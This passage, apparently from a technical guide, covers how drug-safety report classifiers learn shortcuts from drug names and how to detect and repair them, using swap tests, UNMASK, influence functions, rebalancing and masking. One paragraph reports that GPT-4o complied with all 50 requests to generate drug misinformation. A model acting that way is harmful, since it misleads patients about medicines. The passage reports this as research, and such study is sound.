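A drug safety expert should then read the edited reports, without seeing the classifier's predictions, to check that they still make sense. "Took two tablets for a headache" is ordinary for paracetamol but strange for a chemotherapy drug. Some swaps may also change whether a reaction counts as medically important, and developers should exclude those swaps.

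A test on side effects in social media posts illustrates how hard it is to write good edits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences with gaps for a drug and a symptom, then filled each with five drug-name variants. They report results by drug name for only one classifier, and its performance varied only slightly between names. But all the names belonged to four prescription psychiatric drugs, so the test could not have revealed a rule about over-the-counter products. Some of the completed sentences were also awkward, such as "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain."

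### Drug-name swaps in language models

Swapping a generic drug name for a brand name is an especially clean test because both refer to the same drug, so the correct answer should stay the same. For *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this swap in 726 medical exam questions. Two physicians reviewed the edits and removed those that introduced errors or ambiguity. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match over 97% of the brand and generic names when tested directly, so failure to link the names does not explain the drop.

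Gallifant and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the questions, but their evidence is mixed. A large public training collection overlapped with 99% of the test questions in one benchmark and 34% in the other, yet accuracy fell more on the second. If the models relied on memorised wording, one would expect the opposite. The experiment also had no paraphrase control. A model that answers three quarters of the questions correctly has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so random changes to its answers would lower its accuracy too.

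*When Helpfulness Backfires* also suggests that models may have learned that two names are equivalent without using that information. GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests for misinformation that treated a drug's brand and generic names as different medicines, but refused 31 when the prompt explicitly allowed it to.

More recent experiments have tested parts of names. Many drug names contain a standard element that indicates the drug's class, such as the ending "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, invented names such as "dimicillin" and asked what the drugs were. The models could answer that the drug did not exist, but a real ending shifted their answers towards the matching class. The effect was stronger in larger models.

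They also tested how much three smaller models relied on the endings of 653 real drug names. For each drug, they replaced the first part of the name (the stem), the ending or both with meaningless strings. The share of the name's effect that comes from the ending alone is

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{neither}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability with the real name, $p_{\text{ending}}$ with only its ending kept, and $p_{\text{neither}}$ with a fully invented name. The published score averages this ratio over ten invented variants. A triage team could use the same calculation. Suppose a serious report scores 0.33 with the real name, 0.45 with only its ending and 0.85 with a fully invented name. The ending then accounts for (0.45 − 0.85) / (0.33 − 0.85), or 77%, of the name's effect. The classifier would probably also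 underestimate the seriousness of reports about a new drug with that ending.

In a multiple-choice test of one Qwen model, the ending of the drug's name was the main influence for 206 of the 653 drugs. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, reports that the ending was the main influence for 12–18% of drugs in Olmo 3, depending on the question format. For another 51–59%, a real name produced nearly the same answer as an invented one. Ai2 also reports that Olmo 3 relied more on the ending for drugs that were rarer in its training data, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of about −0.2) and appeared only in the multiple-choice format.

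The models rarely mentioned the endings when they explained their answers. For each of the three models, Mo and colleagues examined 70 drugs for which the model's answer had depended on the ending in the earlier test. The models chose the right definition 172 times but mentioned the ending in only 7 of their explanations for those answers.

None of these studies involved judging whether an adverse event report was serious, so how often drug names mislead triage models remains unknown. The studies do show that an invented drug name with a real ending is a poor placeholder. A meaningless string avoids that problem but may make the report look odd. "The medicine" reads naturally, but a classifier might associate such vague wording with consumers' reports. It is safer to try several placeholders and check that they give similar results.

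### How UNMASK confirms a shortcut

The drug-name test requires a suspect. *UNMASK*, which Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava released in August 2026, automates the search for suspects and then tests each one with edits. Its main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, two small transformers trained to label the sentence pairs in MultiNLI as "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". The procedure was:

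1. GPT-4o proposed patterns from unlabelled training examples, each as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty rules. After merging duplicates, 172 of the original 625 rules remained.
3. The system tested whether each rule was associated with a label, with a correction for testing many rules at once. It repeated the test on a separate 30% of the data and kept the ten highest-scoring rules that passed both times.
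4. It looked at examples where the pattern was present but the associated label was wrong, and checked whether the model chose that label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o edited examples to remove the pattern. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the correct label without seeing the original one. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback.
6. The system compared the model's probability for the associated label before and after each edit. It counted the pattern as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

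The third step requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the invented training data, the odds ratio between "drug A" and the non-serious label is (160/10) / (840/990), or about 19, so the name would pass.

For that name, the fourth step would compare serious reports with and without it. If the classifier labels more of the reports with the name non-serious, the name may be responsible, but those reports may also describe milder reactions. The edits help to distinguish between these explanations. In the MultiNLI experiment, all ten patterns passed the fourth step for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

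A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits, half of them from a second experiment on abusive comments. The edits had kept the correct label the same in 94 cases and removed the pattern in 98. A triage team would need its own audit, because deciding whether a reaction is still serious takes medical knowledge.

### Patterns that models did and did not use

The table shows six of the ten MultiNLI patterns. The drop is the average fall in BERT's probability for the associated label.

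| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop in BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | both |
| Second sentence much longer than the first | neither | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | both |
| "There" or "is", then "no" or "none" | contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
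| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | neither model |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one that failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. BERT's probability fell by more than the 3-point threshold. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

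The fourth row is better evidence. On the same 78 edited pairs, BERT's probability fell clearly while RoBERTa's hardly changed (p = 0.91). As the Swedish word scores had suggested, models trained on the same examples can learn different shortcuts, so a company that replaces its triage model should repeat the drug-name test even if the training reports stay the same and the two models have similar overall scores. The two classifiers that MacPhail and colleagues tested had F-measures of 0.698 and 0.700 on ordinary data. But in one set of sentences where the symptom began after the drug was taken, such as "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft", one recognised 48% of the side effects and the other 25%.

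UNMASK confirmed no patterns in two collections of film reviews, although words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels. The edits changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. BERT may still have used those words, because an edit that keeps a review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT recognised the opinion either way. Similarly, replacing "went to hospital" with "was admitted to a ward" should not change a good triage classifier's decision.

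The edits can show that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether it should. In the experiment on abusive comments, all ten patterns passed the check for both models, including mentions of religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, a drop of about 67 percentage points in BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence of abuse.

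Ravuru and Srivastava describe two limits of the edits, besides the restriction to patterns that a simple rule can express. An edit cannot keep everything else in a text fixed. GPT-4o also usually removed several overlapping patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time from the abusive comments, nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT.

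The method also lacks the paraphrase control that Yang and colleagues recommend. The MultiNLI edits started from examples that had the associated label, so the model was often already confident in that label, and a random change would tend to lower the label's probability. The tiny changes in the film reviews suggest that editing alone does not always have this effect, but a matched paraphrase would have tested this directly.

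### Retraining on the confirmed patterns

Once UNMASK has confirmed a pattern, it uses the same rule to group the training data for a repair. A drug name and two labels give four groups: serious reports with and without the name, and non-serious reports with and without it. Taking equal numbers from each group removes the correlation between name and label. Deep feature reweighting, one of several methods that Ravuru and Srivastava tried, then retrains only the model's last layer on this balanced set.

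For the abusive-comment dataset, the researchers measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about eight demographic groups, giving 16 categories. Retraining raised accuracy in the worst category from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study by Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. BERT's average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%.

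Rare drugs would make this repair harder. Only ten serious reports in the invented data mention drug A, so balancing the four groups would leave 40 reports for retraining. Combining many over-the-counter names into one rule would give larger groups.

The same method did not help on MultiNLI, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points. A different repair worked better there: training the main model together with a small one that is given only the shortcut patterns, so that the main model is less likely to learn them. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this repair on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. For example, "The nurse near the patient slept" does not imply "The patient slept". BERT's accuracy rose 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. But on pairs like the nurse example, where the shared words are misleading, it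 rose only from 1.4% to 19.3%.

Repeating the edits after a repair shows how much the classifier still relies on the shortcut. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated them on MultiNLI after retraining BERT's last layer, the model's average response to the confirmed patterns had fallen by 62%, so more than a third of it remained.

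## Reviewing and correcting the training data

After using edited reports to confirm that a classifier relies on a drug's name, developers can look for the cause in the training data. For the over-the-counter case, the CIOMS report advises checking for bias, such as a lack of serious reports. This check matters because missing reports, wrong labels and a real difference between drugs can all produce the same counts but need different responses.

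### Auditing the archive

An audit can start by counting labels for each drug and each class of drugs. In the invented training set, 10 of the 170 reports on drug A are serious (6%), compared with 54% of the reports on other drugs. Counts by class can reveal a gap that doesn't show in the counts for single drugs, for example when ten over-the-counter products have two serious reports each.

Developers should then compare these shares with those in the reports the system will receive. Suppose experts read 40 new reports on drug A, chosen at random regardless of the classifier's score, and find that 13 (33%) are serious. With so few reports, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, but even 20% is far above the 6% in the training data. If the developers had discarded some non-serious reports to balance the labels, every drug's share would have shifted. They should then compare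 drug A's odds of a serious report with other drugs' odds, because discarding reports at random within a label does not change the ratio between them.

If the training data and the new reports agree, drug A probably does produce few serious reports, and the archive is a fair sample. If they disagree, developers can next look for a missing source by counting the reports by sender, year and route of arrival, and comparing the totals with the organisation's own records. In the invented example, hospitals had sent 70 serious reports on drug A to a separate archive. A filter can have the same effect. If serious reports tend to be longer, a limit on text length will remove a larger share of them.

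Finally, experts should relabel a sample of the reports on drug A, including non-serious ones, since any mislabelled serious cases would be among them. Half of the experts could read versions in which "the medicine" replaces the drug's name. If they call more reports serious than the experts who see the name, the name is influencing the labels. Wrong labels can be common. In Sweden, rereading changed 61% of the labels on reports that two classifiers had both got wrong. Suppose experts decide that 16 of the 160 non-serious reports on drug A are serious, including 4 of the 8 that mention a hospital. Drug A then has 26 serious and 144 non-serious reports, and these corrections alone raise the score of the missed report that mentions drug A and a hospital from 0.33 to 0.61.

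Matching similar reports can help an auditor choose which labels to check. Wang and Culotta paired sentences that used different words in similar contexts, and an auditor could pair each report on drug A with a similar report on another drug. If both describe a night in hospital but only one is labelled "serious", the other label is probably wrong. Wang and Culotta's method assumes that the labels are correct, so when the label changes with the drug's name, it would classify the name as a genuine sign of seriousness. The method therefore cannot replace the relabelling.

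### Tracing a missed report to training reports

The audit does not show which training reports led the classifier to miss a particular case. The direct way to find out is to remove one training report, retrain the classifier and see how its prediction changes, then repeat this for every report. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

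$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

$z_i$ is a training report, $z$ is the missed report, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradients measure how the loss on each report changes with the model's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around those parameters. If the result is positive, giving the training report more weight would worsen the prediction for the missed report.

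$H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so using it in full for a large model takes a great deal of computation. Gradient similarity leaves it out and multiplies the two gradients directly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes TracIn as adding up these products over copies of the model saved during training. Both methods reverse the sign, so a positive score means that the training report helps.

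A word-count classifier shows what gradient similarity measures. Leaving aside the constant, the gradient for a report is its prediction error multiplied by its word counts, so

$$\nabla\ell(z_i)^\top\nabla\ell(z) = (p_i - y_i)(p - y)\sum_k x_{ik}\,x_k$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is 1 for a serious report and 0 otherwise, and $x_k$ is the count of word $k$. In the first invented example, a serious report with "paracetamol", "jaundice" and "hospital" scored 0.38. The table compares it with three training reports. The cosine divides the product by the lengths of the two gradients.

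| Words in the training report | Label | Score | Product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paracetamol", "headache" | non-serious | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.41 |
| "paracetamol", "hospital" | non-serious | 0.18 | −0.23 | −0.82 |
| "drug B", "hospital" | serious | 0.82 | +0.11 | +0.41 |

The routine headache report has a product near zero because the classifier already predicts it well. But the classifier learns the shortcut from large numbers of reports like this one. If the archive holds 150 of them, their products add up to −2.7. An expert who reads only the highest-ranked reports would miss this combined effect, so it is better to also add up the scores for each drug.

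The cosine removes the effect of how well the classifier predicts a report. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) chose it partly because it takes little compute. They got less satisfactory results with influence functions, which fits earlier findings that the examples these functions rank highest are often mislabelled or unusual and come up for many different predictions.

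That tendency can help to find wrong labels. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) ranks training examples by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss, because a high value suggests that the label disagrees with the model's prediction. Its test flips 10% of the labels at random and checks whether those examples rank highest. Random flips are much easier to find than biased labelling. With gradient similarity in a word-count classifier, self-influence is proportional to $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the classifier's score and $y$ is 1 for "serious" and 0 for "non-serious". If a report on drug A scores 0.33, a correct "serious" label gives 0.45 and a wrong "non-serious" label gives 0.11. Experts following the ranking would check the correct label first.

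It is unclear how much better these methods work than a simple search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes evaluations in which keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. It also cites work in which simple similarity measures performed as well as influence functions on text classification. Developers could therefore start by retrieving the training reports most similar to the missed one and reading their labels.

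### Finding the part of a training report that mattered

A list of influential reports does not show why they are influential. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to find training examples that made language models more or less misaligned, but could not determine which property of the examples was responsible. Word scores can show which words give a report its influence. In the word-count formula, the similarity is already a sum over shared words, and "paracetamol" accounts for all of the headache report's effect.

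Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to BERT in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, calling it training-feature attribution. In one version, they calculate how a training text's influence on a prediction would change with each of its words. They then collect the top words from the most and least influential texts and look for words that recur. Finally, they edit those words in other texts to check whether the predictions change.

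They tested several versions on film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "8/10". Inverting the rating flipped the predicted label in 34% of the test reviews, so the classifier was using it. Integrated gradients on the test review alone ranked a rating among the top five words in 78% of cases, while the combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%. Since every test review contained a rating, ordinary word scores already had a good chance of finding it.

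The combined method is more useful when the pattern is not visible in the test text. In HANS, the collection of misleading sentence pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words in a test pair does not show whether the model relies on shared words. But training pairs contain both shared and unshared words. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose training pairs by simple similarity, the top word was shared in 72% to 81% of cases, compared with 17% for random choices. With influence functions, the figure was only 38% to 40%.

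They also asked nine graduate students to find words planted in film reviews. The students found 3.7% of the words from influential training reviews alone, 31.6% from word scores on the test reviews, and 47.0% from the combined method. With only nine participants, the difference between the last two figures is uncertain. The 3.7% figure is more informative, because most students who saw only whole training reviews gave up early.

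Bacha and George added a red square to the training photographs of sheep, but not to those of cows, and left the test photographs unchanged. The network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such error, a standard heat map highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square was the cause. Gradient similarity retrieved training photographs of sheep with the square, and the combined method highlighted the square.

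In triage, a search through the training reports could similarly reveal a heading such as "Reason for seriousness", which new reports lack. The sheep photograph is only one example, but a further experiment supports it. In that experiment, as more training images contained the square, accuracy on sheep fell and the method assigned the square more importance.

### Collecting the missing reports

If the audit finds a missing source, the best repair is to add its reports. Suppose the developers recover the 70 serious reports on drug A, and 28 of them contain "hospital", the same 40% share as in the other serious reports. Drug A now has 80 serious and 160 non-serious reports, and the missed report gets

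$$\text{odds} = \frac{1070}{1000} \times \frac{80/1070}{160/1000} \times \frac{428/1070}{50/1000} = 1.07 \times 0.467 \times 8 = 4$$

The predicted probability that the report is serious rises from 0.33 to 0.80. The drug's name still lowers the score, but much less than before. The new probability matches the data. If words occur independently within each label, 32 serious and 8 non-serious reports now mention both the drug and a hospital, so 80% of the reports that mention both are serious.

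The added reports can introduce another shortcut. If all 70 come from hospitals, the classifier may learn to rely on the phrasing of hospital letters. Collecting the non-serious reports from the same source reduces this risk. Developers should also check that the added reports reflect what the system will receive. If they searched worldwide for serious cases on drug A, but only 6% of incoming reports on that drug are serious, the classifier's probabilities for it will be too high.

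### Balancing and reweighting

When no more reports exist, developers can change how much the existing ones count. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, describe joint balancing, which removes the correlation between label $y$ and feature $d$ by giving each example the weight

$$w(y, d) = \frac{P(y)\,P(d)}{P(y, d)}$$

For a serious report on drug A, this weight is 0.5 × 0.085 / 0.005 = 8.5. For a non-serious one, it is 0.53. The drug then counts as if it had 85 reports with each label, so its name has no effect on the odds, and the missed report scores 0.89. But each of the ten serious reports, along with its accidental details, now counts 8.5 times. If three of them happen to mention a holiday, the classifier learns as if about 25 did.

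*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of balancing the training data. The table gives each method's accuracy in the worst group on two text datasets. Each group is a combination of a label and a feature. MultiNLI has the sentence pairs in which negation suggests a contradiction, and CivilComments has online comments that mention demographic groups. The middle column shows which data a developer must sort into groups.

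| Training method | Data sorted into groups | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Balanced sampling | training and validation | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| More weight to the group with the highest loss (Group DRO) | training and validation | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| More weight to examples a first model found hard (JTT) | validation | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last layer on balanced groups | validation | 74.7% | 70.1% |
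| Weights learned with influence functions (GSR) | validation | 78.5% | 71.7% |

Every method gains about 14 to 16 points on CivilComments, and the choice of method matters more on MultiNLI than it does there. Qiao and colleagues' method, GSR, starts from a small set of examples already sorted into groups. It then uses influence functions to weight the remaining examples so that performance improves on the worst group in that set. In the best models, the groups did not end up with equal total weight, so exact balance is not always the right goal.

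GSR's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when Qiao and colleagues changed up to 40% of the labels in the data it was weighting. In a dataset of bird photographs, GSR gave nearly all the mislabelled examples from rare groups weights close to zero. However, the labels in the small sorted set were still correct, so a triage team should have its experts relabel that set first. GSR also lowers average accuracy, as methods that improve worst-group accuracy often do.

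The way developers balance the data can also affect training. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that showing rare groups more often, or giving them more weight, could make worst-group accuracy collapse as training continued. Both methods led to a collapse on the CivilComments dataset. Discarding examples from the larger groups avoided the collapse but left less data. A team can instead stop training before the collapse if it has enough reports from rare groups to detect one.

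### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only a transformer's last layer takes little compute, and it can work if the earlier layers already detect both the drug's name and a hospital stay. The last layer then only has to give the name less weight.

To find out why the method works, Hill and colleagues varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining helped only when its data were better balanced than the original data. On CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of retrained models had a correlation above 0.99 with that of ordinary models trained with the same balance, so the benefit comes from the balance. Retraining is more practical because developers need to sort and balance only a small set of reports instead of the whole archive.

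Some methods need no sorting. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) rescaled the representation before retraining the last layer, so that features with large variation no longer had an advantage. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 points on bird photographs but did not change significantly on MultiNLI. They suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature by their definition, and that the task may require it. Similarly, a triage classifier needs the word "hospital", so a method that suppresses strong features regardless of their meaning could remove good evidence.

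### Adding edited reports

Developers can also create more serious reports on drug A by copying serious reports on other drugs and changing the drug's name. If they copied 150 reports, 60 of which mention a hospital, drug A's name would appear in 160 reports with each label, and the missed report would score 0.89. An expert has to check that the copies make medical sense. Each copy should also be in the same set, training or test, as its original, or the test set will contain near-duplicates of reports the classifier was trained on.

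Evidence from image classifiers supports correcting the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods for correcting very strong shortcuts when data were scarce. The most consistently effective, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds edited images to the training data. It was also the only method that did not require developers to sort the images into groups.

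A lot of earlier work on text used a different kind of edit, which changes the evidence and therefore the label. For example, "spent three nights in hospital" becomes "did not need to go to hospital", and the label changes to "non-serious". *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines how a model trained this way may learn only the kinds of evidence the editors changed. A classifier trained on edited hospital stays, for instance, might still overlook disability. *CoBA* (2025) uses edits that target several spurious correlations at once, and reports better results on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

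Automatic editing can also repeat the correlation it is meant to break. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, showed that added examples may fail to remove a model's dependence on a spurious feature if the system that writes them guesses the most likely context. For example, a language model asked to turn a chemotherapy report into one about paracetamol might also make the reaction milder, because mild reactions are more typical of paracetamol.

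### When data repairs fail

Balancing can do harm if the drugs really differ. Suppose drug A's 10 serious and 160 non-serious reports are a fair sample. Of the 158 that do not mention a hospital, 6 are serious. If these 158 contain no other useful words, the original classifier gives each a score of 0.06, which is about right. After joint balancing, each scores 0.50, so a classifier with a cut-off below 0.50 would flag them all, raising 152 false alarms to catch 6 serious reports.

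Schrouff and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when predicting whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful. They added a spurious marker to common words, changing "the" to "thexxxx", for example. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but accuracy on data like each model's own training set fell from 66% to 57%. On data where the marker was unrelated to the label, the balanced model was slightly more accurate overall (58% against 56%).

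Serious reports may also be too rare for developers to collect enough. A drug with two a year would take 35 years to supply 70, so developers may have to combine all over-the-counter products into one group. They also need serious reports for testing, and measuring a recall of about 50% to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 of them. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models and adjusting their settings became unreliable when the validation data had too few rare examples.

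Removing one correlation can leave another in place. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell small digits from large ones in images where the colour of a noise band usually matched the label. After they balanced the colours, the network reached 88% accuracy on images without the correlation, and 84% in the worst group. When the position of a green cross also matched the label and they balanced only the colours, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group.

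In triage, a classifier trained on data balanced by drug name could still rely on "pharmacy" or on a form heading typical of consumer reports. Balancing several features at once soon leaves too few reports in each group. Three yes-or-no features and two labels make 16 groups, and with only ten serious reports on drug A, some would probably be empty.

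## Keeping the feature away from the classifier

When developers cannot collect or rebalance enough serious reports, they can try to stop the classifier from using the suspect feature, which in the over-the-counter case is the drug's name. They can withhold the product field, hide drug names in the text, train the model to rely less on them, or remove information about the names from the trained model.

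### Leaving out the product field

Reporting forms usually have a separate field for the product, which is easy to withhold from a classifier. Bergman and colleagues withheld it from the first Swedish classifiers to avoid bias related to the product or the patient. They also deleted all digits to protect people's identities, which would have removed doses such as "500 mg". Drug names in the free text remained.

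By contrast, *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization* (Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues, 2023) describes decision trees that Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre, trained on 175 features, including each drug's generic name, brand name and class code. The model reached an AUC of 0.921, and the generic name was among its most important features. However, it predicted whether a report needed in-depth clinical review, not whether the reaction was serious. A drug's name may be good evidence that a report needs review, for example if the drug is new.

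The Dutch model received each name as a number called the weight of evidence:

$$\text{WOE} = \ln\frac{\text{share of reports needing review that have this name}}{\text{share of other reports that have this name}}$$

If we apply this formula to the invented data, with "serious" in place of "needing review", drug A gets ln(0.010/0.160) = −2.77. This is exactly what the name contributes to the log-odds in the naive Bayes example, so the coding would build the shortcut into the classifier's input. The number is also unreliable for rare drugs. A drug with one serious and three non-serious reports gets −1.10, and one more serious report would change that to −0.41.

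Withholding only the generic name would achieve little, because the brand name and class code identify the same drug. The length of the free text, another of the most important features in the Dutch model, can also mislead. Lieber and colleagues explain that this text includes follow-up information, which the centre requests more often for interesting cases. Length therefore partly reflects a decision assessors have already made, and a new report has no follow-up information yet.

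Neither study compared the same model with and without the product field, so we can't tell from them how much leaving it out helps or hurts.

### Replacing drug names in the text

Developers can also replace drug names in the description with a placeholder such as "the medicine", both in the training data and in new reports. They should replace all drug names, because if they replaced only over-the-counter names, the placeholder would appear in the same reports and the classifier could learn the same false rule from it.

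A name that the software misses keeps its full effect. Suppose the software finds drug A in 80% of the reports that mention it, regardless of label. The name remains in 2 serious and 32 non-serious reports. The ratio is still 1 to 16, so naive Bayes still divides the odds by 16 for any report that contains the name.

Misspelled drug names that escape masking can lower scores more than the correct names did if they are more common in non-serious reports, perhaps because consumers make more spelling mistakes. Suppose one misspelling of drug A remains in 1 serious and 40 non-serious reports. It divides the odds by 40, so a report that contains it and "hospital" scores 0.17, compared with 0.33 for the correctly spelled name before masking. Masking can also miss brand names, for example if the list includes "paracetamol" but not "Doliprane". Developers can build the list from a product database,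 add misspellings found in the reports, and read a sample of masked reports to count the names that remain.

Training on masked text doesn't protect a model from names that the masking later misses. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained a neural network to predict people's occupations from online biographies, after deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his". When they tested it on biographies that still contained "she", it gave the word much more attention than a network trained on the full text did. They attribute this to word embeddings, which let a network respond to words that weren't in its training data. Attention is weak evidence of influence, but a transformer pretrained on general text containing "paracetamol" could respond similarly if the masking missed that name.

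Masking can also hide useful evidence. "She was given adrenaline" suggests emergency treatment for an allergic reaction, but that clue is lost when the sentence becomes "she was given the medicine". Developers could use the product field to identify the suspected drug and mask only its name, but "paracetamol" would then stay visible in reports where the patient took it alongside the suspected drug.

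### Penalising the model for relying on listed words

Instead of hiding words, developers can penalise the model during training for relying on them. The main experiments concern abusive comments, where words such as "gay" and "muslim" often cause false alarms. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, added a penalty to the usual training error:

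$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} a_i^2$$

Here $I$ is the set of listed words in the text, $a_i$ is the attribution score of word $i$ under integrated gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A drug name with a score of −0.6 would add $0.36\lambda$ to the total. The model can reduce this penalty by relying less on the name, but it must then use the rest of the text to keep its error low.

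Liu and Avci trained a small neural network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, of which 9.7% were toxic. Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. They also tried replacing every listed word with the same token. The last column adds up how far each listed word's false alarm rate is from the overall rate, measured on artificial sentences.

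| Training method | F-measure on Wikipedia comments | AUC on artificial sentences | Differences in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Listed words replaced | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

Both methods made the model treat the groups almost equally, but replacing the words made it miss more toxic comments. If toxic comments also made up 9.7% of the test set, recall was about 64% with standard training, 52% with replacement and 67% with the penalty. Liu and Avci suggest that replacing the words with a single token removed other information the model could have used.

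The penalty also worked on an already trained classifier. Two more passes through the data removed nearly all the differences between groups, with an F-measure of 0.720. This could suit a company that wants to correct its existing system. The penalty slows training considerably. Training from scratch took 30 minutes with the penalty instead of one, or 6 minutes with a rougher approximation of integrated gradients.

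Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tested a similar penalty on BERT. They used a different attribution method, which hides a word while a language model varies the words around it. The training data were posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and the list contained 25 words for groups of people. They also tested the classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these words but virtually no hate speech, so nearly every error there was a false alarm. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

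| Training method | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| Listed words removed | 68% | 60% | 90% |
| Weak penalty | 70% | 69% | 83% |
| Strong penalty | 64% | 69% | 90% |

The strong penalty reduced false alarms on news articles as much as removing the words did, with recall 9 points higher but precision lower. This advantage did not reappear on a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Removing the words gave the highest recall there, 57% compared with 54% for standard training, but the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

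In triage, a drug name causes missed reports instead of false alarms. The penalty squares the score, so it discourages influence in either direction. On the artificial sentences, Liu and Avci found that it also nearly removed the differences in misses between listed words, with the sum falling from 3.51 to 0.11. But the five listed words whose average scores they report all pushed towards "toxic" before the penalty, whereas the drug name pushes away from "serious". The penalty also needs a list of words, so it can miss misspellings and brand names left off the list. Liu and Avci acknowledge this problem, and add that their model ignores a listed word even when someone uses it as an insult.

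A word can have a low attribution score and still influence the classifier, as the example of "no need for hospital" showed. Developers should therefore check a classifier trained with a penalty by swapping drug names, because this test doesn't depend on the score that the training was designed to lower.

### Removing information inside the model

Developers with access to a model's internals can try to remove the information there. Many recent methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers in a layer as a combination of many internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what an internal feature responds to, such as female pronouns, but this is much harder to do with the original numbers.

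Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted every label perfectly. They then took these steps:

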